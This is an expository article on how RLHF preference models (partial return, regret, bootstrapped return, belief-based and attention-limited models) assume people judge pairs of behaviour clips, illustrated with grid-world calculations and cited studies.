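# Bounded rationality in preference elicitation: whether people's judgements track optimal behaviour, and how to test it

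## What a comparison of two behaviours is taken to show

Preference elicitation means asking people to choose between, rank or rate options to find out what they value. In artificial intelligence, it has become a common way to give a system a goal that nobody can write down as a formula. A person watches two short stretches of behaviour and picks the better one. An algorithm uses many such choices to work out a rule for scoring behaviour, and the system then trains to score well. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and developers apply it to simulated robots, video games and language models.

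An algorithm that infers people's values from their choices must rely on an assumption about how they choose. If the assumption is poor, the algorithm can infer the wrong values even when every answer is honest. People judge quickly, with partial knowledge, and cannot work out every consequence of what they see. Reasoning under such limits is called bounded rationality. Do judgements made this way follow optimal behaviour closely enough for a machine to learn from them what people want, and how could we test this?

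### From a choice to a reward function

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set out the procedure in a form that much later work has kept. The system has a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The policy acts for a while, at random to begin with, and the software cuts out segments, which are sequences of states and actions lasting one or two seconds. A person sees two segments and may answer that one is better, that they are equally good, or that they cannot be compared.

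A database stores the pair of segments, σ₁ and σ₂, with two numbers, μ₁ and μ₂. The numbers are 1 and 0 if the person preferred σ₁, 0 and 1 if the person preferred σ₂, and one half each for a tie. If the person could not compare the two segments, the pair does not enter the database.

Next comes the reward function, a rule that gives each step of behaviour a number for how good it is. Nobody can observe the one in the person's head. The algorithm therefore looks for an estimate, r̂, under which the recorded answers are as probable as possible, which is the method of maximum likelihood. In practice it minimises the cross-entropy loss:

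loss(r̂) = −Σ [ μ₁ log P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂ | r̂) + μ₂ log P(σ₂ ≻ σ₁ | r̂) ]

The sum runs over all recorded pairs, and P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂ | r̂) is the probability that the person would prefer σ₁ if r̂ were the true reward function. If the person chose σ₁, a candidate r̂ that gave this answer a probability of 0.88 adds −ln 0.88, or about 0.13, to the loss. A candidate that gave it 0.12 adds about 2.12, so the fit moves away from that candidate.

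Finally, the policy trains on r̂ by ordinary reinforcement learning, trying actions and shifting towards those that earn more predicted reward. Its new behaviour supplies new segments. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes the process as four repeating phases: collecting behaviour, eliciting preferences, inferring the reward and optimising the policy.

Comparisons are attractive because people need only recognise good behaviour, not produce or describe it. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about an hour of human feedback. For their standard tasks, they gave contractors a one- or two-sentence description of each one and had them compare several hundred to several thousand pairs of behaviours, spending three to five seconds on each pair.

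The loss is incomplete until somebody specifies the term P, as Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) point out in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. P is called a preference model because it expresses whatever the designer believes about human judgement.

### Optimal behaviour in a small grid

A walker moves around a three-by-three grid one square at a time, up, down, left or right. The episode ends when the walker reaches the goal in the top right corner. The walker's square is the state, the move is the action, and each step has a reward of −1. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode. A direct walk from the bottom left corner takes four steps and has a return of −4, while a six-step walk from the same corner has a return of −6.

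Some tasks count later rewards for less by multiplying each reward by a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With γ at 0.9, a walk of two steps would have a return of −1 − 0.9 = −1.9. Knox and colleagues mostly set γ to 1, so that each step counts in full, and γ is also 1 in the grid.

The optimal value of a state, written V*, is the return a walker can expect from there if every move from then on is the best one. In this grid it is simply minus the length of the shortest route:

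| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | −2 | −1 | 0 (goal) |
| **Middle** | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| **Bottom** | −4 | −3 | −2 |

The optimal advantage of an action, A*, compares it with the best action available. It is defined as A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s), where Q*(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s plus the optimal value of the next state (averaged over the possible next states if the outcome is random). From the central square, a step to the right has a reward of −1 and leads to a square with a value of −1. The total is −2, which equals the value of the central square, so the advantage is 0. A step to the left has a reward of −1 and leads to a square with a value of −3. The total is −4, so the advantage is −2, because the walker has used one step and needs another to undo it. No action has an advantage above zero, because V*(s) is the value of taking the best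 action.

On this picture, a person who judges walks in this grid has in mind the rule "every step costs 1 until the goal". The algorithm is given only the walks and the person's answers, and must infer the rule from them.

### The logistic choice rule

The standard way to fill in P is to give each segment a score and let the chance of preferring one segment rise smoothly with its lead:

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [score(σ₁) − score(σ₂)]))

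The rationality parameter is β. At β = 0 the person chooses either option with equal probability, and as β grows the person picks the higher score more reliably. The two walks from the bottom left corner have returns of −4 and −6, so the shorter walk leads by 2, and with β = 1 the rule predicts that the person will prefer it 88 per cent of the time. If the longer walk had taken only five steps, because the walker bumped into the outer wall once, the figure would be 73 per cent. Doubling all the rewards would have the same effect as doubling β, which is why many formulas leave β out.

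The rule comes from psychology, where it is named after Roger Shepard and Duncan Luce, who published their versions in 1957 and 1959. Luce required that the odds between two options not depend on what else is on offer. It follows that each option has a weight, and that the chance of choosing it is its share of the total weight. If the weight is exp(β × score), the rule reduces to the logistic formula for two options. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry had used the same form for paired comparisons in 1952. Christiano and colleagues liken it to the Elo ratings of chess, in which the difference between two players' points is used to estimate the probability that one beats the other. They also assume that the person answers at random one time in ten, since real judges still make mistakes even when the difference is enormous. This caps the predicted probability at 95 per cent.

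For complete walks from the same start, the natural score is the return. Segments that end early are harder to score. From the central square, a walker can reach the goal in two steps or retreat to the bottom left corner in two steps, and both segments have a total reward of −2. The partial return model predicts that people would call this a tie, because they compare the rewards collected, while the regret model predicts that they would favour the first segment, because they compare departures from the best behaviour.

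### Limits on reasoning, and two kinds of error

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon criticised economists' usual model at the time, in which a chooser has ample knowledge, stable preferences, and the skill to calculate which option ranks highest. He found no evidence that people perform such calculations in complex situations. In chess, for example, sixteen moves in the middle game, eight by each side, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. Simon worked through two positions, looking only for lines that led to clearly won positions, and needed to examine fewer than 100 variations in each.

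Simon later wrote, in *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), that rationality "is bounded when it falls short of omniscience". People do not know all the alternatives, are unsure about events outside their control, and cannot calculate the consequences. They often search until they find something good enough and then stop, which he called satisficing. For example, a house seller who has settled on $15,000 takes the first offer of at least that amount. This does not make people foolish. Simon noted that the economist Gary Becker used "irrational" for any departure from maximising, and so would have applied the word to what Simon called bounded rationality.

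Simon was writing about people who choose their own actions. Someone who judges another's behaviour faces much the same difficulty, because recognising the best move requires some idea of the other available moves and where they led. A judge who satisfices might accept any walk of six steps or fewer and so call the four-step and six-step walks a tie, whereas the logistic rule with β = 1 predicts a clear majority for the shorter one.

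The effect of these errors depends largely on whether they are random or systematic. Random errors do little harm, and their frequency gives information about the difference in score between two options. If a person prefers one walk to another in 73 of 100 repeated comparisons, the log odds are ln(73/27), or almost exactly 1, which equals the difference in score when β = 1. Baron (2012), in *The point of normative models in judgment and decision making*, reserves the word bias for systematic deviations, such as the tendency to choose a default option when another is as good or better.

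Collecting more answers does not remove a bias. If a barrier in the grid separates the goal from the square to its left, that square still looks closest to the goal, but the walk from it takes three steps, compared with two from the central square. A judge who goes by eye will keep favouring segments that end beside the barrier, and more such answers would only increase the algorithm's confidence in the wrong order. The logistic rule accounts for random error through β, but it does not account for this bias.

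### Three ways to miss what a person values

Suppose the judge prefers the segment that ended beside the barrier. There are at least three possible explanations for this preference, and they require different remedies.

The judge may not have noticed the barrier, or may not have worked out the detour. Either would be a *knowledge gap*, meaning that the judge cannot tell which behaviour is optimal. Any model in which people respond to departures from the best behaviour requires that they can recognise those departures, and Knox and colleagues grant that this will be less true where the judge has less expertise. A contractor with two sentences of instruction can probably recognise a backflip, but may not recognise a sound move in the middle game of chess.

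The judge may instead have seen the barrier and known the route was poor, but taken the question to be about where the walker ended up. This is a *question gap*, meaning that the person can tell which behaviour is optimal but answers a different question. Buying a winning lottery ticket, for example, was a bad bet with a good result, and "which is better?" can be about either the bet or the result. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can give both sorts of answer, and that training or interface design can tip them towards one or the other. People may also choose an answer for the effect it will have. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Treiman and colleagues in which annotators who believed they were shaping a learning system sometimes overrode their own judgement to instil a norm.

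People who lack the knowledge to answer a question can end up answering a different one. In Milwaukee in the 1930s, Simon watched two officials who ran the city's playgrounds together. They seemed to agree on the programme's aims, yet they quarrelled constantly over how to divide money between maintenance and play supervision. Neither could measure what another dollar would achieve in either area, so each relied on something he could see. The public works official saw a playground as a green space in a grey city, while the recreation official saw it as a place where children played under adult guidance.

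The third explanation is a *value gap*, which means that the person judging either has no settled view or is not the one whose interests count. For example, the judge may never have thought about whether a walker should hurry, or may be a contractor judging a system that other people will live with.

Evidence that views can be this unsettled predates RLHF. *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making* (Bell, Raiffa and Tversky, 1988) discusses an experiment in which McNeil and colleagues asked patients, graduate students and physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between two treatments. Of every 100 people, treatment A killed 10 at once and left 38 alive after five years; treatment B killed none at once and left 26 alive after five years. When the figures were given as deaths, 61 per cent chose B, compared with 37 per cent when the same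 figures were given as survivors. Most participants who learned that their answers were inconsistent were inclined to change one but did not know which. Bell and colleagues conclude that orderly preferences of the kind economists draw "do not really exist", though it may sometimes help to construct them.

That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. A choice between an early death and a later one is about as hard as choices get, and people may have firm views about easier ones. Still, logic doesn't require a person to have a view on every pair of options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* calls the axiom that everybody can rank any two options "more mathematical convenience than principle of rationality". The problem arises in RLHF when a contractor says that two clips cannot be compared. Christiano and colleagues' procedure discards such pairs.

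### How people judge, how they should, and how to get them there

Arguments about preference models often go wrong because two people are answering different questions. Decision researchers have distinguished three such questions since the 1980s. The descriptive question is how people make judgements. The normative question is what standard to evaluate those judgements by. The prescriptive question is how to bring people closer to that standard, given how they judge now. Baron assigns the descriptive question to empirical psychology, the normative to philosophy, and the prescriptive to something like engineering.

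Baron insists on separating the standard for good judgement from descriptions of how people judge. Anyone who derives the standard from what people do, on the assumption that people are rational, will conclude that people are rational and that nothing needs improving. Preference learning has the same problem. If the algorithm assumes that answers follow the reward function apart from random noise, it will find a reward function that makes the answers look as sensible as possible, and will treat biases as values. Checking for bias requires a standard that does not come from the answers. Such a standard is hard to find for decisions, because the right choice usually depends on what the chooser values. One option is to teach participants a reward function and then test whether their judgements agree with it.

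The word "normative" has a special sense in this literature. Knox and colleagues use it to ask which preference model one would want people to follow, judged by how much people's answers would then reveal about the reward function. By this standard, a person could reason impeccably and still give answers from which an algorithm learns little. The descriptive question is how well each model predicts the answers people actually give. A model might do well on one question and badly on the other.

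Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues take up the prescriptive question. They try to bring people's answers closer to a formula the algorithm already assumes, rather than look for a formula that fits people better. They do this by showing people extra information, training them or rewording the question. They stress that they want to change only how people turn their reward function into answers, not the reward function itself.

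That aim suits a question gap, but with a value gap it is less clear what there is to leave alone. Bell and colleagues imagine a Mr Johnson who cannot decide between options A and C. A helpful analyst invents a third option, B, and Johnson finds that he prefers A to B and B to C, so he supposes that deep down he must prefer A to C. He may be right, but the analyst might equally have found an option D that led him just as comfortably to the opposite conclusion.

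## Five accounts of what people compare

The logistic rule turns the difference between two scores into a probability, but it does not specify what the scores measure. A person comparing two segments might add up the rewards in each, look for mistakes, consider how much each segment improved the agent's position, guess what will happen next, or consider what this particular agent is capable of. Researchers have turned each of these into a preference model. All five use the logistic rule, and β is 1 in every example below, so only the score differs.

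### Adding up the rewards

The partial return model is the simplest of the five and still the most common. A segment's score is the sum of its rewards:

score(σ) = Σ r(sₜ, aₜ)

Christiano and colleagues used this score in 2017, as did nearly all the influential work on RLHF in the next few years. Its practical advantage is that it depends only on the candidate reward function, r̂, so it can be computed without knowing how the environment works or what the best behaviour would have been.

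The model assumes that nothing outside the clip affects the answer. It also assumes that people give a reward in the first step the same weight as a reward in the last. Christiano and colleagues note that discounting later rewards would also have been reasonable. Knox and colleagues are wary of building in a fixed discount factor, because economists and psychologists have found that people do not usually discount the future at a constant rate. Discounting probably matters little in clips that last a second or two.

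Ignoring everything outside the clip matters more. In chess, go or football, the reward stays constant until the game ends, so any two clips of equal length from the middle of a game have the same partial return, however well or badly the players are doing. The model therefore predicts that people will choose between them at random.

Christiano and colleagues' experiments suggest that people do look beyond the clip. In Enduro, an Atari racing game, an algorithm that explores at random has trouble learning to pass other cars. The human judges tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, and the system trained on their answers outperformed a standard algorithm trained on the game's score. The judges' answers were more useful than the partial return model would predict, because the judges gave credit for rewards that had not yet arrived.

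### Looking for mistakes

Knox and colleagues describe two clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car speeds towards the wall, and the clip stops just before the crash. In the second, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. Only the second clip contains a penalty, so the partial return model favours the first. If the penalty for a scrape is 1, the model predicts that 73 per cent of people will prefer the first clip. Knox and colleagues suspect that most readers would choose the second.

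They propose that people instead respond to regret, which measures how much a segment's actions gave up against the best available actions:

regret(σ) = Σ [V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)] = −Σ A*(sₜ, aₜ)

The score is regret with its sign reversed, so the segment with less regret is more likely to be preferred. A segment has zero regret if every action in it was optimal, and positive regret otherwise. The car that escaped has zero regret if a scrape was the best outcome still possible. The speeding car has a regret of 50 if it can no longer avoid a crash that carries a penalty of 50, even though the crash happens after the clip ends.

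When each action has only one possible result, there is a shorter way to calculate regret. Each step then loses V*(sₜ) − [rₜ + V*(sₜ₊₁)]. In the sum over all steps, the value of every intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel and leave

regret(σ) = V*(start) − [Σr + V*(end)]

where Σr is the partial return.

Suppose a walker is three steps from the goal, in a grid large enough to walk away from it, and each step costs 1. In one segment the walker takes two steps towards the goal and ends one step from it. In the other the walker takes two steps away and ends five steps from it. Both segments have a partial return of −2, so the partial return model predicts a 50 per cent split. The regrets are:

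- towards the goal: −3 − (−2 − 1) = 0
- away from the goal: −3 − (−2 − 5) = 4

With a lead of 4, the regret model predicts that about 98 per cent of people will prefer the segment that heads for the goal. Knox, Stone and colleagues show a similar pair step by step in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. The optimal advantages of the steps sum to −4 in one segment and 0 in the other.

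Regret also depends on where a segment starts. Suppose another walker begins one step from the goal, steps away and then steps back. This segment has a partial return of −2 and ends one step from the goal, just like the segment of the walker who came directly from three steps away. But the second walker wasted two steps, a regret of 2, so the regret model predicts that 88 per cent of people will prefer the direct walk. Someone who looked only at the rewards and the final position would judge the two segments equal.

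The regret model is harder for an algorithm to use. The best behaviour depends on the reward function, so each time the algorithm revises r̂, it must work out the best behaviour again before it can calculate regret. Knox and colleagues reduce this work by preparing a set of policies in advance and using them to approximate the optimal values, but learning is still slower than with partial return. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that partial return remains attractive partly because it is simple, though they accept the evidence that it describes people less well.

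### Good decisions and good luck

In the grid, a good decision always leads to a good result. When chance plays a part, a bad decision can turn out well, and a person has to choose whether to reward the decision or the result.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore treat the change in expected return as a model of its own:

score(σ) = Σr + V*(end) − V*(start)

This is the reward collected during the segment plus the improvement in the agent's prospects. It measures how much better off the agent became, whether through skill or luck. The formula is the short version of regret with its sign reversed, but that version doesn't measure the regret of the decisions when outcomes depend partly on chance.

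A lottery adapted from Knox and colleagues separates the two. A safe action gives a reward of 0. A risky action gives either a win or −10, with equal probability, and the episode then ends. A person compares a clip in which the risky action wins with a clip of the safe action.

If the win is 9, the gamble is worth (9 − 10)/2 = −0.5 on average, so the safe action is better. The risky segment has a regret of 0.5 and the safe one has none. The regret model predicts that 38 per cent of people will prefer the risky segment, even though the gamble won. If the win is 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so the safe segment has a regret of 0.5 and the risky one has none. The model then predicts that 62 per cent will prefer the risky segment. It makes the same predictions for a clip in which the gamble lost, because the decision was the same.

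The partial return model compares 9 or 11 with 0, and in both cases predicts that more than 99.9 per cent of people will prefer the lucky gamble. The model based on the change in expected return makes the same predictions, because both clips end the episode and the value of their shared starting state cancels. Both models rank the outcomes in the same order whether the gamble was wise or foolish.

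The regret model's prediction crosses 50 per cent when the best decision changes, and this matters more than how far the prediction is from 50. The figures of 38 and 62 per cent are close to 50 only because the gamble is nearly fair. If all the rewards were ten times larger, the figures would be about 1 and 99 per cent.

Knox and colleagues' derivation shows where luck enters. Regret compares V*(sₜ) with Q*(sₜ, aₜ), which averages over everything that could have happened after the action. The change in expected return uses what did happen. The difference between them is

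luck(σ) = Σ [rₜ + V*(sₜ₊₁) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)]

and so the change in expected return equals luck minus regret. For the winning gamble with a prize of 9, luck is 9.5 and regret is 0.5, which gives 9.

Whether people count luck depends on which question they think they are answering, as with the winning lottery ticket. Someone teaching a system to decide well should ignore luck, because praising lucky gambles teaches the system to gamble.

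### Do people recognise the best behaviour?

Regret and the change in expected return both rely on optimal values, including the value of the position where a clip stops, so both will be poor descriptions of a judge with a knowledge gap. This is the most serious objection to the regret model. A beginner at chess can see that one player has captured a queen but may not see that the capture loses the game.

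Knox and colleagues compare their assumption that people recognise optimal behaviour to one in imitation learning, where a system learns by copying people. Many algorithms there assume that the people behave optimally, perhaps with some random error. The comparison shows that the assumption is common, but not that it is true. It may also be less safe for judges than for demonstrators. Researchers can choose demonstrators who are good at the task, whereas RLHF is attractive partly because it can use judges who are not good at it themselves.

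Their practical reply is stronger. They designed a delivery game in which people could easily spot bad behaviour but would struggle to find the best route from most positions, and the regret model still predicted people's answers better than partial return did. A model can be useful even when its assumptions are only roughly true. But people may have relied on something that only resembled regret, such as whether the vehicle seemed to be getting closer to its destination, so this result does not show that they recognised optimal behaviour.

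The logistic rule allows only for random mistakes, so consistent ones are harder to handle. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) aim to handle them in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*. They point out that one reason to build AI systems is to help with decisions that people cannot make well, and that the assumption of correct beliefs is hardest to defend in those tasks.

### The judge's own view of the future

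Marklund and Van Roy propose that people add up the rewards they see and then add their own estimate of what will follow:

score(σ) = Σr + V_judge(end)

Marklund and Van Roy call this the bootstrapped return, because it completes the return with an estimate of the part still to come. That estimate, V_judge, is whatever the judge believes and need not be accurate. Knox and colleagues had briefly considered a similar score that used the true optimal value instead, on the hunch that people might pay attention to where a segment ends but not to where it began.

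Their main example is a robot looking for treasure. In a simple version, there are seven squares in a row, with the treasure on the seventh and the robot on the second. Each step reduces the robot's reward by 1. In clip A the robot takes one step left, and in clip B it takes two steps right.

A judge who thinks the left end is a dead end expects six more steps after clip A and three more after clip B. The scores are −7 for A and −5 for B, so this judge will probably choose B (88 per cent). A second judge has the same goal but believes that the row wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. This judge expects one more step after clip A, which gives scores of −2 and −5, and will probably choose A (95 per cent). The partial return model predicts that 73 per cent of people will choose A whatever they believe, because A is the shorter clip.

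Suppose that the row does not wrap around, the judge thinks it does, and the algorithm has the correct map. If the algorithm assumes that choices reflect regret, it cannot explain why a judge who wants the treasure would favour a step in the wrong direction, so it infers that there is something rewarding on the left. An algorithm that assumes choices reflect bootstrapped return estimates two functions from the answers, one for rewards and one for the judge's expectations, and can assign the mistake to the expectations. Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under certain conditions, this method can recover what the judge wants even when the judge's beliefs are wrong.

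The same idea helps with the judge who overlooks the barrier in the three-by-three grid. Suppose two segments have the same partial return, but one ends beside the barrier and the other in the centre. The judge expects a further return of −1 from the square beside the barrier and −2 from the centre, while the true values are −3 and −2. The judge therefore has a 73 per cent chance of preferring the segment that ends beside the barrier, although that ending is worse. An algorithm that estimates V_judge could learn that this judge overrates the square beside the barrier.

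This works only if the judge is right about what the clip shows, though the judge can be wrong about what comes next. The model also treats the judge's beliefs as fixed, although somebody who watched a robot bump into the left wall would presumably stop believing that the row wraps around. Marklund and Van Roy suggest extending the model so that beliefs change with the clip. The model also has no term for the starting state, so it predicts a tie between the walker who came straight from three steps away and the one who stepped away from the goal and came back. If people notice wasted steps, the model does not account for it, though Marklund and Van Roy mention that one could add a term for the start.

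One piece of their evidence for the model is weaker than it looks. They cite Christiano and colleagues' finding, in simulated robotics, that the learned reward functions assigned reward to behaviour that usually comes before high reward, and suggest that people's choices reflect rewards they expect later. But that finding came from runs with 1,400 labels, which software produced by comparing the actual rewards within each clip. A learned reward function can therefore seem to reflect later rewards even when the answers do not. The Enduro result, which involved human judges, is better evidence.

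### What this agent can manage

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* that people judge an action partly by what they think the agent can do. Their example is a driver choosing between a short road along a cliff edge and a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but not for one who sometimes drifts across the lane. A person might watch a car drive safely along the cliff and still prefer the inland route, because the car that learns from their answer may be less careful.

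Their belief-based model takes the regret model and replaces the optimal agent with the one the judge has in mind:

score(σ) = Σ A_belief(sₜ, aₜ)

A_belief(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then behaving as the judge expects the agent to behave, minus the value of behaving that way from the start. Unlike an optimal advantage, it can be positive, because an action may be better than the judge expected.

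Suppose a risky move takes the agent to a junction, where it earns 10 if it handles the next move well and loses 10 otherwise. A safe move leads to 0. The person sees one clip of each move, and the risky clip stops at the junction, so neither clip contains a reward. If the person believes the agent will succeed with probability p, the risky move is worth 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10.

At p = 0.9, the risky move is worth 8, and the model predicts that more than 99.9 per cent of people will prefer it. At p = 0.3, it is worth −4, and about 2 per cent will. The predicted preference reverses at p = 0.5. The regret model predicts a strong preference for the risky move in every case, since an optimal agent would always win. The partial return model predicts a tie.

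Nothing in this environment is random, because the agent's next move decides the result. Dandekar and colleagues explain that the judge still faces a gamble, because the judge's answer influences only the present move.

If 98 per cent of people choose the safe move, an algorithm that assumes the regret model would conclude from this comparison alone that even the better result at the junction is worth −4. It would infer that the judges disliked the agent winning, when they wanted it to win but doubted that it would.

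In a driving study, Dandekar and colleagues found that changing people's beliefs about a car's abilities could change their answers. They also propose that a judge ought to hold whichever belief produces the answers that help the agent learn the best policy it can. If the agent can carry out any policy and receives unlimited answers without errors, the judge should assume optimal behaviour, as in the regret model. If the agent has limits, such as weak software or unreliable steering, the judge should have in mind the best behaviour the agent can achieve.

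They tested this with simulated judges in a seven-by-seven grid that had a goal worth 200 and two cliff squares worth −200. The agent made a fixed share of its moves at random, and the judges assumed a share that might be right or wrong. Accurate beliefs usually led to better returns, though the benefit was fairly small for agents that made more random moves. When the agent made no random moves, judges who assumed this produced an average return of 7.92, while those who expected random moves produced 3.49 at best. When half of the moves were random, judges who assumed there were none did worse than those who knew the truth (−8.45 against −7.36), because their answers taught the agent to walk too close to the cliffs. But when a tenth of the moves were random, judges who assumed there were none did better than those with accurate beliefs (3.11 against 1.47).

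Real judges would find this ideal hard to follow because they would have to predict how well a system will perform after future training. Dandekar and colleagues accept that the ideal belief may require knowledge that nobody has. The ideal also implies that a person whose values stay the same should sometimes judge the same two clips differently, depending on which agent will learn from the answer.

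### Where the models agree

The following table shows the predicted percentage of people who prefer the first segment in each comparison. The percentages for the last two models are for a judge who has a correct map and expects the walker to take the shortest route after the clip ends.

| | Towards the goal or away | Lucky gamble or safe action, win of 9 | Lucky gamble or safe action, win of 11 | Risky or safe move, success believed 90% likely | Risky or safe move, success believed 30% likely |
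|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Partial return** | 50 | over 99 | over 99 | 50 | 50 |
| **Regret** | 98 | 38 | 62 | over 99 | over 99 |
| **Change in expected return** | 98 | over 99 | over 99 | over 99 | over 99 |
| **Bootstrapped return** | 98 | over 99 | over 99 | over 99 | 2 |
| **Belief-based** | 98 | 38 | 62 | over 99 | 2 |

No two rows are the same, but the models agree in many situations. If each action has only one possible result, there is no luck, so regret is the change in expected return with its sign reversed, and the models based on these two quantities make identical predictions.

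If the segments also start in the same state and both reach the end of the episode, these models make the same predictions as partial return. The value of the starting state cancels, and the value of the end state is zero because no more rewards can follow. For example, the four-step and six-step walks from the bottom left corner have regrets of 0 and 2, so the shorter walk leads by 2, just as it does on partial return.

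The bootstrapped return reduces to partial return if the judge expects no reward after the segments end, or if both segments end in the same state. It matches the change in expected return if the judge's estimates are correct and both segments start in the same state. The belief-based model becomes the regret model if the judge believes the agent will behave optimally.

Knox and colleagues also consider a more general score that gives separate weights to V*(start), Σr and V*(end). Weights of 0, 1 and 0 produce partial return, and weights of −1, 1 and 1 produce the change in expected return. Researchers can estimate the weights from people's answers instead of choosing between these two fixed formulas.

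These overlaps limit what an experiment can show. If people compare only complete walks from the same corner, their answers will fit partial return and regret equally well, however many answers the researchers collect. Researchers can tell these two models apart only if some clips stop early or start in different places. They can tell regret from the change in expected return only if the task also involves chance. Knox and colleagues' delivery game did not involve chance, so the answers they collected support regret and the change in expected return equally.

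## Models of limited attention, foresight and knowledge

The five accounts differ in what they assume people compare, but all of them model mistakes with one number, the rationality parameter β. At β = 1, a person who faces a lead of 2 chooses the worse segment 12 per cent of the time, regardless of who the person is or what the segments look like. Other models describe where the mistakes come from. People may overlook something, look only a few steps ahead, or misunderstand how the world works, and each of these produces a different pattern in their answers.

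### What a single rationality parameter assumes

A fixed β makes testable predictions. If β is zero or more, people should choose the better segment at least half the time. Equal leads should produce equal error rates. Mistakes should be independent, so a person who erred yesterday is no more likely to make the same error today.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) still mentions a justification for the logistic rule, based on the principle of maximum entropy. If all we know about choosers is how well their choices score on average, the logistic rule is the one that adds no further assumptions. It is therefore a sensible starting point, but only until we learn something else about the choosers.

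Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argue that a realistic model would be personal, contextual and dynamic. An expert can judge situations that a novice cannot, a doctor may check an AI system's output more carefully than somebody using a phone assistant, and a person's energy and motivation change over a session. Their position paper contains no experiments and consists largely of open questions. They concede that researchers use simple models because these make learning tractable.

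There is good evidence that people differ in how reliably they judge. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, analysed 31,854 judgements that Tavares and colleagues had collected from 25 people. On each trial a person saw two rotated bars and chose the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the right answer and the size of the gap. The β fitted to each person's choices ranged from 0.45 for the least reliable person to 2.70 for the most reliable. When the gap is one level, these values predict that the two people would be right 61 and 94 per cent of the time, while the pooled value of 1.14 predicts 76 per cent for everybody.

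With more than two options, the rule also has trouble with near-duplicates. Suppose a walker can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and the two routes are equally good. The rule gives each a probability of 50 per cent. If we add two more routes on the right that are almost the same as the first, the probability of going left falls to 25 per cent, because the rule counts four separate options. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, correct this by dividing each route's weight by its total similarity to the routes on offer:

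P(ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) / Σ s(ξ, ξ′)

Here ξ is a route, R(ξ) is its reward, and s(ξ, ξ′) measures how similar two routes are. The three routes on the right now share the weight of a single route, and the left route keeps its 50 per cent.

Bobu and colleagues recruited 80 people online and excluded three who failed an attention check. One group had one good route on each side, and 47.5 per cent went left. The other group had one good route on the left and three on the right. Given the first group's choices, the logistic rule predicts that 23 per cent of the second group will go left, and the corrected rule predicts 47.5 per cent. The actual figure was 41 per cent. This counts clearly against the logistic rule, but a group of 37 is too small to show that the corrected rule is right. The correction matters when people pick one option from many, but not in a paired comparison, where the two segments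 are equally similar to each other and the correction cancels, leaving the ordinary logistic rule.

Dependence between mistakes is a more general problem. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, imagine a commuter who takes route A four days running although route B is shorter. If B is worth 1 more than A and β = 1, the logistic rule gives A a probability of 27 per cent on the first day and still gives it 27 per cent on the fifth. Laidlaw and Dragan instead apply the rule to whole policies, which amounts to saying that people choose habits:

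P(π) ∝ exp(β × expected return of π)

Suppose there are only two possible habits, taking route A nine days in ten or taking route B nine days in ten. In this model, the probability of taking route A is 35 per cent before the first day, 74 per cent after one day on A, and 90 per cent after four days on A.

Both models were tested on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The players' goal was known, so a wrong reward function could not explain a bad prediction. In all three kitchens, the logistic rule predicted the players' next actions no better than chance. The habit model did nearly as well as a model trained on many other recordings of human play.

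In the route study and the Overcooked study, people chose actions for themselves. For judgements, the easiest check is to ask the same question twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of answers from a language model and repeated their judgements three days later. They favoured the same answer in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. The logistic rule would produce this figure if people had an 80 per cent chance of picking a particular answer each time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Agreement was low where people had first called an answer only "slightly better", which also fits the rule. But asking twice detects only random error, so it would miss the mistake of a judge who never notices the barrier in the three-by-three grid and gives the same wrong answer both times.

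### Attention has a price

Economists have a theory of why people overlook things. In models of rational inattention, which build on work by Christopher Sims, information is available but costs effort. A person decides how much to gather by maximising

expected payoff − κ × information gathered

where κ is the price of a unit of information. In the standard solution, the log odds of choosing option 1 over option 2 are

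α + (u₁ − u₂) / κ

where u₁ and u₂ are the payoffs and α is the person's leaning before looking. The rationality parameter then has a meaning: it is 1/κ, so people are less reliable when information is expensive.

Xing uses this result to motivate a simpler model of feedback, in which the log odds are

η + βΔ

Δ is the difference in value that the judge would see after careful thought. β measures attention and can differ from one comparison to the next. The default, η, includes anything that shifts the answer regardless of value, such as the order of the options.

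In this model, a comparison can end in a near tie for two reasons. If Δ = 0.2 and β = 1, people prefer the better option 55 per cent of the time because the options are nearly equal. If Δ = 4 and β = 0.05, they also prefer it 55 per cent of the time, but because they rarely notice what makes it much better. An algorithm with a fixed β infers a small difference in both cases. That inference would be a serious mistake if one of the answers read well but contained a dangerous error.

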